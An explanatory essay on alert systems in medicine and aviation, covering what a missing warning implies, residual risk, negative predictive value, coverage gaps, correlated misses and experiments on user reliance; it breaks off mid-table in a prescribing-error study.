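# Designing alerts when a missed warning can be taken for a sign of safety

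## What silence from an alert system can mean

An alert system monitors for a hazard and gives a signal when the hazard seems likely enough to report. Examples include smoke detectors, tornado warnings, cockpit warning lights and hospital monitors. Because the hazards are usually rare, these systems are silent most of the time, and the people who depend on them have to decide what the silence means. People in medicine, weather warning and transport all face the questions of how much a missing alert should reassure users and what a designer can do when it reassures them too much.

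Prescribing software, one of the most common alert systems in medicine, compares each new drug order with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and warns the doctor if it finds a dangerous match. In the simulated system that Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues built for *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), the user could withdraw the drug, or override the warning and give a reason. If the software finds no match, nothing appears and the order goes ahead. The doctor therefore has to make a decision, and leaves a record of it, only when an alert appears.

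Chloe Burgess, a nurse who lived in Southampton, spent four years taking two antidepressants, amitriptyline and paroxetine, together with ivabradine, which slows the heart. She died in September 2023. The coroner, Nicholas Walker, thought it likely that the drugs had interacted to raise her blood level of amitriptyline, and that this, together with her heart medication and an episode of sleep apnea (pauses in breathing during sleep), had caused a fatal disturbance of her heart rhythm. He warned in his report, *Chloe Burgess* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), that toxicity can build up gradually when the body fails to metabolize amitriptyline. According to Chemist+Druggist's *Pharmacy systems under scrutiny after drug interaction ‘sudden death’*, he was also concerned that the combination triggers no alert on the software that family doctors and pharmacists use.

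Walker's account of the interaction is a judgment of what was likely, and the BBC reports in *Drugs combination warning following nurse's death* that he formally concluded she died of natural causes, to which the combined medication contributed. These findings do not support saying that the missing alert killed her. He also found that the people treating her did not appreciate the danger, but that does not establish that they checked the software and took its silence as a sign of safety. Still, the combination raised no alert, and four years without trouble could only have added to the impression that it was safe.

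### The four outcomes

In any one case, the hazard is either present or absent, and the system either gives an alert or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System gives an alert** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **System stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, call a correct alert a "hit" and a correct silence a "correct rejection". The terms come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines tell signal from noise. A silence is a miss whenever the hazard is present, whether or not anything in the system has broken. If the coroner was right about the drugs, the silence in Burgess's case was a miss, even though the software may have worked as designed.

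Two figures describe how an alert system performs. Its sensitivity is the share of real hazards for which it gives an alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases for which it does. People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are wrong, which can be far larger when the hazard is rare. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the hazard is present, depends on where the system is used. Two hospitals can run the same software and have quite different base rates because one treats sicker patients on more drugs.

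Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate describe how often a system alerts in cases whose true state is already known. A doctor who sees no alert has to infer the patient's state from the silence. The probability that a hazard is present despite the silence (the residual risk) depends on the base rate as well as on the system.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one case. For prescribing software, it can be a single order. Systems that monitor a patient over time are harder to score, as Handler, Feied and Gillam explain in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2022). Such a system repeatedly forecasts whether an event will occur within a set window, so several alerts and several silences may belong to the same event. A system that forecasts the next 24 hours once a day, at midnight, can give at most one minute's warning of an event at 12:01 a.m.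 Silence from such a system applies to only one window, and the screen may not show when that window ends.

### Two ways to detect more hazards

Many alert systems compute a score, such as a probability or a grade of severity, and give an alert when the score is above a threshold. A perfect system would score every dangerous case higher than every harmless one, but in practice the scores overlap. A designer can try to catch more of the hazards in two ways.

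The easy way to reduce misses is to lower the alert threshold, which turns some silences into alerts without changing the predictor. Some of those silences were misses and others were correct, but the system cannot distinguish them because it gave both groups much the same scores. Lowering the threshold therefore detects more events but also produces more false alarms. Dixon and colleagues note that designers can typically choose the threshold. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, observe that designers tend to set it very low, on the fail-safe principle that in safety-related work a missed event usually has worse consequences than a false alarm.

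The other way is to build a predictor that better separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, which generally requires new information. The hospital study *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that some false alarms occurred because the software didn't use individual patients' characteristics, such as QTc. QTc is a measurement from a heart tracing, and a long value indicates a higher risk of a dangerous rhythm. Some drug combinations lengthen it further. Software that uses QTc can raise the risk score of a patient whose QTc is already long and lower the score of one whose QTc is normal. The designer can use this improvement to catch more hazards at the same false-alarm rate, give fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity, or do some of both.

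Adding a missing drug combination to the database improves the program's ability to separate dangerous combinations from safe ones, because it supplies information the program lacked. Changing the alert threshold cannot achieve this, because a combination with no entry has no score to compare with the threshold.

Anyone who judges a new version of an alert system needs to know which route its makers took. Either route could make the new version "catch more", so evaluators can tell which was used only by measuring the false-alarm rate on the same cases.

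### Four meanings of the same blank screen

When a prescribing program gives no alert, it may have checked the order and found no problem. In that case, the drugs were in its database, the patient's record was correct, and the score was far from the alert threshold. People hope silence means this, and for most orders it probably does.

The program may also have checked the order and scored it just under the threshold. Handler and colleagues point out that a user who does not know how the system works cannot tell whether it strongly predicts that the event will not happen or came close to predicting that it will. They add that in many settings users do not know the system has made a negative prediction at all, and may assume that a rare event will not occur unless someone notifies them. When a hospital raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, more cases fall just below it, and the screen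 does not show doctors the change.

Silence can also mean that the system doesn't check for the hazard. In its reply to the coroner, the Royal College of Physicians (2025) pointed out that the British National Formulary (BNF), the prescribing reference that doctors use across the UK, lists neither paroxetine nor amitriptyline as interacting with ivabradine. Prescribing software often uses the BNF as its reference source, so an interaction missing from the BNF can be missing from the software too. *Response from National Institute for Health and Care Excellence* (2025) referred the coroner to the BNF as the body best placed to deal with his concerns. The college's point about ivabradine does not explain why paroxetine with amitriptyline should raise no alert. That pair could be missing from a program's database or graded too low to trigger a warning, and a doctor would see no difference on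 the screen.

Other gaps come from the way the programs work. The shortcomings of interaction software listed in *Opioids, Polypharmacy, and Drug Interactions* include checking drugs only in pairs and relying largely on published interactions, which leaves out those that pharmacologists could predict from the drugs' known properties. Such a program would check Burgess's three drugs as three separate pairs and would have no entry for their combined effect in a patient who also has sleep apnea. No program can check a drug that is missing from the record, such as one the patient buys over the counter. A system's coverage is the share of cases it actually examines. If its makers measure sensitivity only on those cases, the figure leaves out every hazard outside them.

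Lastly, the system may not be working. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had this problem while replacing its electronic health record. The VA Office of Inspector General found that a coding error in the new software had sent inaccurate medication and allergy information to sites still using the old record. According to The Hospitalist, patient safety managers across the VA's health service then learned that checks for drug interactions, duplicate orders and allergies were not functioning as expected. Before that notice, a doctor at one of the older sites would have had little reason to question a missing alert. Engineers use the term "silent failure" for a fault like this, which stops alerts without showing that anything is wrong.

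Sometimes alerts are absent because somebody has turned them off. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Disabling prescribing system alerts may have led to hospital paracetamol overdose* concerns a patient, Mrs. Hughes, who received two drugs containing paracetamol at the same time. Two doctors, two nurses and a pharmacist all missed the duplication. NHS England noted in December 2025 that electronic prescribing systems can warn of such duplicates. It suggested that the warning had been disabled in this hospital, but this was an assumption rather than a finding.

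A doctor who knew which of these meanings applied would act differently for each. After a clear result, she could go on to the next patient. If the score were just under the threshold, she might look again if the patient were frail. If the database did not cover the drugs, or the checks were down, she would have to work as if she had no software. She usually does not know which meaning applies, and she may well guess a more reassuring one than the true one. *Overdependence on Technology* (Campbell, Sittig and colleagues, 2007), a qualitative study of computerized order entry, reported that users held false expectations about how accurate the data were and how the system processed them.

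### Compliance and reliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to an alert system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as if the hazard is present because the system gave an alert. Reliance is dropping one's own checks or precautions because it gave none. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) tentatively proposed them as two possible dimensions of trust in a warning, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) made them the center of a general analysis. The 2004 paper uses the example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburetor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who acts against ice when the light comes on is complying, while one who doesn't think about the carburetor because the light is off is relying.

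Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that a rational user would base compliance on how often the system is right when it gives an alert, and reliance on how often it is right when it stays silent. A system might deserve much compliance and little reliance, or the reverse. Experiments have since tested how far real users follow this reasoning.

Alarm systems exist largely to free people from watching a process continuously, as Onnasch and colleagues describe, so that they can attend to other work. Relying on them is therefore not a failing in itself, and a pilot who inspected the carburetor as often with the light as without it would gain little from having one. Reliance becomes a problem when the system is silent because it missed something. Lyell and colleagues use the term omission error for a user's failure to notice a problem because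 the software did not alert them to it. A patient comes to harm through the software's silence only when the software misses a problem and the user then makes an omission error.

The harm from a miss also depends on where the system sits in the workflow. Handler and colleagues imagine software that predicts which newly admitted patients will deteriorate. In one arrangement, the software assigns beds by itself, and a miss sends a very sick patient to an ordinary ward. In the other, a physician chooses the bed first, and the software alerts her only if it predicts that a patient she has sent to an ordinary ward will deteriorate. A miss then loses a chance to correct her but adds no new harm. Prescribing software resembles the second arrangement, since the doctor chooses the drug before the program checks it. But the more doctors rely on the program to find drug interactions instead of looking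 for them themselves, the closer it comes to the first.

When an alert system misses fewer hazards, its silence becomes a better sign of safety. The better detection prevents harm directly, but the more reliable silence also gives users better grounds for giving up their own checks, so fewer people are looking when the system does miss something. Lyell and colleagues describe more accurate software as the intuitive remedy for over-reliance, but object that even though the total number of errors may fall, people rely more on highly accurate automation and are less able to notice when it fails. Whether better detection reduces harm overall depends on how many hazards the system still misses, and on how many of those missed hazards users would have caught if they had kept checking.

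## How much a missing alert should reassure

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence, uses the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate to give the risk that remains when no alert comes. The calculation is easiest to follow in counts.

If 100 of 100,000 cases contain the hazard, a system with a 5% false-alarm rate gives false alarms in 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases and no alert in the other 94,905. The number of hazards among the cases without an alert depends on the system's sensitivity.

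| | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 60 | 90 |
| Misses | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Correct silences | 94,905 | 94,905 |
| Residual risk | 40 in 94,945 (about 1 in 2,400) | 10 in 94,915 (about 1 in 9,500) |
| Positive predictive value | 1.2% | 1.8% |

With no system, the risk is 1 in 1,000. When a system with 60% sensitivity is silent, the risk is about 1 in 2,400, which should reassure a user only a little. At 90% sensitivity, it is about 1 in 9,500. A reviewer who overlooked nothing would have to check about 2,400 silent cases by hand to find one miss by the weaker system, and about 9,500 to find one by the stronger.

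The alerts barely improve, and with either system users see more than 50 false alarms for every correct alert. By contrast, reducing false alarms improves the alerts but barely lowers the residual risk. At 90% sensitivity, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the positive predictive value from 1.8% to 8.3%, but lowers the residual risk only from 1 in 9,500 to 1 in 9,900. How often alerts are correct is therefore a poor guide to how much a missing alert should reassure, although people seem to use it as one. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, participants did not rely on a system whose alerts were wrong a quarter of the time, even though nine in ten of its all-clear signals were right.

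Written as a formula, with b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, the calculation is:

residual risk = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are misses, and the denominator is the share with no alert. When the hazard and false alarms are both rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the residual risk is roughly b(1 − s), the base rate multiplied by the share of hazards that the system misses.

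The base rate matters as much as the miss rate. On a hospital ward where the hazard is ten times as common, the risk is still about 1 in 940 when the 90% system gives no alert. This is slightly higher than the risk in the original 100,000 cases with no system.

### Why the negative predictive value flatters

Evaluations often report the negative predictive value, which is 1 minus the residual risk. In the example it is 99.96% at 60% sensitivity and 99.99% at 90%. Both figures look nearly perfect, even though there are four times as many misses at 60% sensitivity. A system that never gave an alert would score 99.9%, because 99,900 of its 100,000 silences would be correct.

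In the 1880s, Lieutenant John Finley of the Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for tornadoes, according to the US National Weather Service's history *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. He claimed that 95.6% to 98.6% of his forecasts were accurate. He would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had forecast "no tornadoes" every time. His figures measured overall accuracy, which counts both correct alerts and correct silences. For a system that never alerts, overall accuracy equals the share of silences that are correct.

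*RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* puts more weight on a high negative predictive value when a disease is rare, to minimize missed cases. But a poor test can also reach a high value most easily when the disease is rare. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* points out that even a test with low sensitivity can have an acceptable negative predictive value if few people have the condition.

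A better measure of what the system contributes is how often it stays silent in hazardous cases compared with harmless ones. It is silent in a share 1 − s of the hazardous cases and a share 1 − f of the harmless ones. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which silence changes the odds:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

In the example, there are 100 hazardous cases and 99,900 harmless ones, so the odds of a hazard are 1 to 999. A missing alert multiplies these odds by the negative likelihood ratio, which is the share of hazardous cases that get no alert divided by the share of harmless cases that get none. At 60% sensitivity, the ratio is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. At 90%, it is 0.105, and the odds fall to about 1 to 9,500. The ratio is exactly 1 for a system that never alerts or alerts at random, whatever the base rate.

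*AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, a German article on software that reads heart tracings, gives a rough scale. A factor below 0.1 makes the disease very unlikely, a factor of 0.2 to 0.5 is moderate evidence against it, and a factor above 0.5 is weak evidence. These labels assume that the disease was not very likely to begin with. If half the patients have it, a factor of 0.1 still leaves a risk of 9%.

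The difference between negative predictive value and sensitivity matters in hospital software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the Epic Sepsis Model version 2 on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals in the Boston area. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It ran without showing staff anything, and the researchers counted a score of 25 or more as an alert. The negative predictive value was 98.5%, but the sensitivity was only 62%. The results by age, below, show the difference more clearly. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's figures.

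| | Patients under 34 | Patients over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations with sepsis | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 67.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.8% | 32.2% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Negative predictive value if the system never alerted | 99.3% | 93.0% |
| Factor by which silence multiplies the odds | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The software's negative predictive value was highest in young patients, at 99.5%, even though it missed 35 of their 54 cases of sepsis. The value is that high mostly because sepsis is rare at that age. The factor correctly shows that a missing alert was more informative in older patients, although those without an alert were still at much higher risk than young patients without one.

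Eye screening provides a more extreme example. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested software that analyzes retinal photographs at a health center in Moga, India. For macular edema, a swelling that threatens central vision, the software had a negative predictive value of 96% but a sensitivity of 26.5%. The absence of an alert multiplied the odds of macular edema by about 0.74, so a patient with no alert had nearly the same risk as before the test.

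The article on the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule nevertheless recommends predictive values over sensitivity, because a clinician starts from the test result and wants to know about the patient. That is sound advice for a doctor deciding what to do next, who needs to know the remaining risk. Someone choosing between two systems should compare the factors, because they don't make a system look better just for being used where the hazard is rare. But a factor measured in one group may not hold in another, as the two age groups show.

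### Cases the system never examined

So far the calculation has assumed that the system examined every case. Suppose that 5% of the 100,000 cases never reach it, and that the hazard is equally common among them. Then 95 hazards are in cases it examines and 5 are in cases it does not. At 90% sensitivity it misses 9.5 of the 95 on average, so 14.5 hazards receive no alert, about a third of them because the system never examined the case. The average risk across all cases without an alert rises from about 1 in 9,500 to about 1 in 6,600, while the risk for an unexamined case is still 1 in 1,000.

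The gap in coverage matters more as the predictor improves. At 99% sensitivity, a system that examines every case would leave a residual risk of about 1 in 95,000. If 5% of cases go unexamined, the risk is about 1 in 16,000, and about 84% of the hazards that raise no alert are in those unexamined cases. Making the predictor perfect would then catch less than one more hazard on average, while extending the 99% system to the remaining cases would catch about five.

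The sepsis software has a gap of this kind. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four US health systems. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. They then set each site's threshold to give 60% sensitivity among the remaining patients. At the University of Michigan, which had the highest share of excluded cases, this works out to a usable alert before the onset of sepsis in about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, but anyone who took 60% as the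 chance of a warning would have overestimated it.

Cases a system cannot examine may also be more dangerous than average. If the hazard were twice as common in the unexamined 5%, the gap would account for more than half of the silent hazards at 90% sensitivity, and the residual risk would be about 1 in 5,000. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found that people with unreadable eye images were older than those with readable images and had higher rates of every medical condition the researchers considered. But poorer overall health does not necessarily mean more of the disease being screened for. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* followed up 799 patients in a US program for American Indians and Alaska Natives whose images had been unreadable. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them, although milder disease might have been. That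 program also referred people with unreadable images for an examination, so it did not treat an unreadable image as a clear result.

Some gaps are easy to predict. None of the algorithms in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* could process mammograms of women with implants, or examinations that departed from the standard four views. Gaps are harder to notice when software accepts an image it should have rejected. In the Moga study, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, including 21 with cataracts, while the software rejected only four. It returned results for more than 99% of the eyes, including dozens that the graders could not read.

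### Misses gather in particular kinds of case

A residual risk of 1 in 9,500 is an average over all cases without an alert. If the system misses one type of hazard much more often than others, a missing alert is weaker evidence of safety from that type than the average suggests, and stronger evidence of safety from the rest.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, tested two commercial systems that mark nodules, or small spots, on CT scans of the lungs. Three senior radiologists agreed on one important nodule in each of 100 patients. One system missed 13 of these nodules and the other missed 14. Most of the missed nodules were ground-glass opacities, which are hazy patches through which the vessels of the lung remain visible. The first system missed 12 of the 29 ground-glass opacities and none of the 66 solid nodules, and the second missed 11 and 2. The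 remaining 5 nodules were a mixture of the two types. Overall sensitivity was therefore about 87%, but it was about 60% for ground-glass opacities and nearly 100% for solid nodules. In a further 50 patients from a second hospital, the systems missed 5 and 6 of 17 ground-glass opacities.

The paper places the blind spot at a density of about −730 Hounsfield units, on a scale where air is −1,000 and water is 0. The evidence for this figure is weaker than for the pattern by type, because the researchers measured the density of the nodules that the systems missed but not of those they found. They therefore could not show that detection fails at that density. The missed opacities also ranged widely, from −839 to −574 in the main group. The study included only patients with nodules, so it cannot give a residual risk for people being screened.

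Other kinds of software also tend to miss faint findings. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, radiologists who reviewed the missed findings often described them as "subtle" or "small". The software failed to identify 38 opacities, but it still marked the X-ray as abnormal in 25 of those cases.

How much the lung-CT blind spot matters depends on what the missed nodules would have become. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that persistent ground-glass opacities are malignant more often than solid nodules (up to 34%, compared with 7%). They also note that opacities no larger than 5 millimeters often hardly grow, and that finding them can lead to needless surgery.

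A Swedish screening trial found a similar miss rate but more reassuring results for patients. Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, scanned 990 women aged 54 to 74 who had smoked heavily. Two radiologists read each scan, and the researchers compared their findings with those of a commercial AI system. Of the 207 scans with a positive or intermediate finding, the system missed the nodule in 23 and placed it in too low a risk category in 6, a miss rate of 14%. It missed none of the cancers that doctors had treated by the study's cutoff date in April 2025. Under newer European criteria, which use nodule volume, all 29 cases counted as negative.

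The system in Stockholm detected only solid nodules and the solid parts of mixed ones, so many of its misses were nodules that the study counted but the system was not built to find. Its sensitivity was 86% for all nodules that needed follow-up, but it had so far missed no cancers that needed treatment soon. A designer has to decide which of these groups counts as the hazard before calculating how much a missing alert should reassure, and a screening program may reasonably choose the narrower one.

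The evidence for the narrower definition is still thin. Doctors had diagnosed only 15 lung cancers, and a system that missed one in ten would have about a one-in-five chance of missing none of them. Another 14 women with positive scans had no diagnosis or treatment by the cutoff date, mainly because their lesions were small ground-glass opacities, which this system was not designed to detect. The radiologists could also see the AI's report while reading the scans, so they may have overlooked some of the same nodules, and the comparison would not have counted those as misses. The Stockholm result makes it less likely that many urgent cancers fall in the system's blind spot, but it doesn't show whether the slower ones matter.

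### Why repeated silences add so little

One silence from the 90% system multiplies the odds of a hazard by 0.105. A second silence multiplies them by 0.105 again only if the checks are independent once the true state of the case is fixed, meaning that a hazard missed by one check is no more likely than any other hazard to be missed by the next. If so, two silences lower the risk to about 1 in 90,000. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that under this condition even a weak test eventually gives the right answer if repeated often enough.

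The condition fails when misses cluster. Suppose that 8 of the 10 hazards missed by the 90% system are of a type it can never detect, and that it missed the other 2 by chance. A second run will probably catch those 2 but miss the same 8. The residual risk falls from 1 in 9,500 to between 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 12,000, depending on whether the false alarms also repeat. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states the general rule: when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. If the system runs again on unchanged data, it gives the same result, so a second missing alert provides no further reassurance.

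The sepsis software, for example, calculates a new score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, 25% of the scores from the four hours before the onset of sepsis were above the threshold. If the scores were independent, all 16 in a four-hour period would fall below it in only about 1% of cases. In fact, the software never flagged 40% of the patients who developed sepsis. Some had fewer than 16 scores before onset, but that cannot explain such a large difference. A long run without alerts for one patient therefore adds little new information until her condition changes or a new test result arrives.

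An alert may also be missing because the hospital has muted it. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the software's ability to separate patients who would soon develop sepsis from the rest fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct.

A second system from another company is more independent than a second run of the first, but the two can still tend to miss the same cases. The two lung-CT systems missed 13% and 14% of nodules, so if their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 2 nodules in 100. But both had trouble with ground-glass opacities, so even if their misses were unrelated within each type of nodule, both would miss nearly 5 in 100. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a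 question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests, against 13% expected by chance, and that more accurate models agreed more. This is only indirect evidence about alert systems, because the study measured which mistake the models made rather than how often they failed together, but it gives a buyer reason to ask for the joint miss rate of two systems instead of multiplying their separate ones.

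Human readers can miss some of the same cases as an alert system. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used records from Norway's breast screening program. The 10% of mammograms with the highest AI scores included 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 38% of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due. If the system flagged only that 10%, a missing alert would multiply the odds of a cancer that radiologists can find by about 0.08, and the odds of an interval cancer by about 0.69. A missing alert is therefore least informative about the cancers that radiologists are also likely to miss. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read the mammograms before a human did. The human reader missed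 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Those 32 may have been hard to see, or the missing alert may have led the reader to look less carefully.

The overlap is only partial, and second readers do catch errors. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, at least one of three systems found eight brain hemorrhages that both radiologists had missed. But the researchers reviewed only the 385 scans on which at least one radiologist or system had reported a hemorrhage, and accepted the other 3,517 as negative. A hemorrhage missed by both radiologists and all three systems would therefore have counted as a correct negative.

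Some hazards can't be found by rereading the same image. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and still judged 19 of the earlier mammograms negative, even though they knew cancer had followed. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that repeating a test under the same conditions may not provide independent evidence, and recommends using a different kind of test where one is available. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the AI had marked the right place on the earlier mammogram for only three of 18 interval cancers. Nine of the 18 were eventually found on MRI, eight as lumps that could be felt, and one on a chest CT.

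## What people do when no alert comes

A hazard that the system misses is less likely to cause harm if people keep checking carefully when no alert comes. Researchers study this by designing a system to miss some hazards and counting how many of those hazards people also miss.

The silent miss rate is the share of hazards people overlook when the system is present but gives no alert. To interpret it, researchers need the unaided miss rate, the share people overlook in similar cases without the system. Without that comparison, a high silent miss rate might only mean that the hazards were hard to find. The alerted miss rate, the share people overlook despite a correct alert, shows how much the system helps when it works.

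### Where people look while the system is silent

Eye tracking shows reliance most directly. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone. The pilots followed a route, searched a camera image for small camouflaged targets, and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred during the flights.

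One group had no alert system, and a second heard a correct alert for every failure. The third group's system gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers told pilots whether their system was perfectly reliable and, if not, which kind of error to expect more often.

| | No alert system | Perfect system | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
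|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Failures detected in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to first look at the gauges in busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

The last row counts from the alert, or from the failure itself for pilots with no alert system. Pilots with a perfect system looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots with none, and performed no worse. Pilots whose system missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no system, but detected fewer failures when busy. The gaze figures come from quiet periods, so these pilots may have watched the gauges when they had time and stopped when other work became demanding. The detection rates are rough because each group had only about ten pilots, with ten failures each.

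These results largely fit the theory, developed from Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, that misses lower reliance and false alarms lower compliance. After an alert, pilots with the miss-prone system looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with the perfect one. Pilots who had heard false alarms took about 16 seconds to look, and then studied the gauges for about 7.5 seconds longer before responding.

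The exception was that pilots whose system gave mostly false alarms watched the gauges about as much as pilots with no system, although their system alerted them to nearly every failure. False alarms seemed to have weakened their trust in the system's silence as well as in its alerts. Two earlier drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, suggested the same. More misses affected only reliance on the system's silence, while more false alarms appeared to affect both that reliance and the response to alerts, but the measurements were too imprecise to settle the question.

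### Why false alarms weaken reliance too

Dixon and colleagues designed a more sensitive test. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic because the safe range changed every 30 seconds. A failure occurred in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alert system and another had a perfect one. The third group's system detected every failure but gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's system gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

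The researchers measured joystick errors in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert, when a student who trusted the silence could ignore the gauge and steer well. The false-alarm group had the highest average steering error, 243 on the experiment's scale. Silence was never wrong for this group, so trusting it should have let them steer as well as students with the perfect system. The average was 182 in the group whose system missed most failures, and roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect system or none. The gap between 243 and 182 could be chance, but the gap between the false-alarm and perfect-system groups was too large for that.

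Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The alerts may have interrupted the students so often that their steering suffered. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so students may have concluded that the system was unreliable in general. Or they may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster, which would not mean that they distrusted the silence. But students in this group also took longer to respond to alerts, so if they were preparing, it did not speed them up.

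Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found what looks like the opposite. Student pilots did a steering task while watching a display of nearby aircraft, with alerts for possible collisions. When the system became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied less but steered better, which suggests that they relied more.

Dixon and colleagues added false alarms to a system that missed nothing, so its silence was already completely reliable. Wickens and Colcombe instead lowered the alert threshold. In the version with a single level of alert, false alarms rose from 10 to 16 in 34 harmless encounters, and misses fell from 10 to 4 in 46 conflicts. The share of silent cases that contained a conflict therefore fell from 29% to 18%, which gave the pilots a good reason to rely more on silence. A designer who lowers a threshold should expect the extra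 false alarms to reduce this reliance and the drop in misses to increase it. These experiments do not establish which effect is usually larger.

Real systems make both kinds of error, so Wiczorek and colleagues tested systems that did too. Sixty students at Ben-Gurion University looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each shown for two seconds. Half the images contained it. A red cue before an image meant "threat" and a green cue meant "no threat". The researchers measured reliance by how much less willing students were to report a threat after a green cue than when they had no cues.

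In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on the green cues, but the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time did not rely on them at all. But raising the accuracy of green cues from 75% to 95% did not change students' compliance with red cues. Students learned after every image whether they had been right, so unnoticed misses alone cannot explain the result. The students saw a green cue where most alert systems would show nothing, and people might treat an empty screen differently.

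*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) appears to report the same experiment more fully. The pattern showed in how readily people reported a threat and how quickly they answered, but not in how confident they said they were. A hospital that surveyed its staff about their trust in an alert system could therefore miss a change in how much they relied on it.

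Misses can also reduce reliance sharply. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses reduced reliance disproportionately, while compliance fell only after a much larger drop in the accuracy of alerts. But a miss can have this effect only after someone discovers it. Users often recognize a false alarm immediately, while in ordinary use a miss may stay hidden for years.

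Removing false alarms may therefore make people rely more on an alert system's silence, even if the system misses as many hazards as before. In the earlier worked example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% still left only 8.3% of alerts correct. That is far below the 75% at which students in the experiment showed no reliance, so the experiment doesn't show how staff would respond to that change.

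### When prescribing software misses an error

Lyell and colleagues measured the unaided, alerted and silent miss rates in one experiment with their simulated prescribing system. They recruited 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees at Australian universities. Each student worked through nine scenarios, entering three or eight medicines for an imaginary patient in each. One medicine in every scenario was dangerous for the patient, and in one scenario it was potentially lethal.

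In three scenarios, the software alerted students to the dangerous medicine. In three others, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alarm for a safe one. In the remaining three, the checks were off, and the students knew it. The researchers left out some scenarios in which a planned interruption had not occurred.

| | Scenarios | Error overlooked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks (unaided) | 324 | 159 | 49.1% |
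| Correct alert | 338 | 28 | 8.3% |
| No alert for the error | 356 | 277 | 77.8% |

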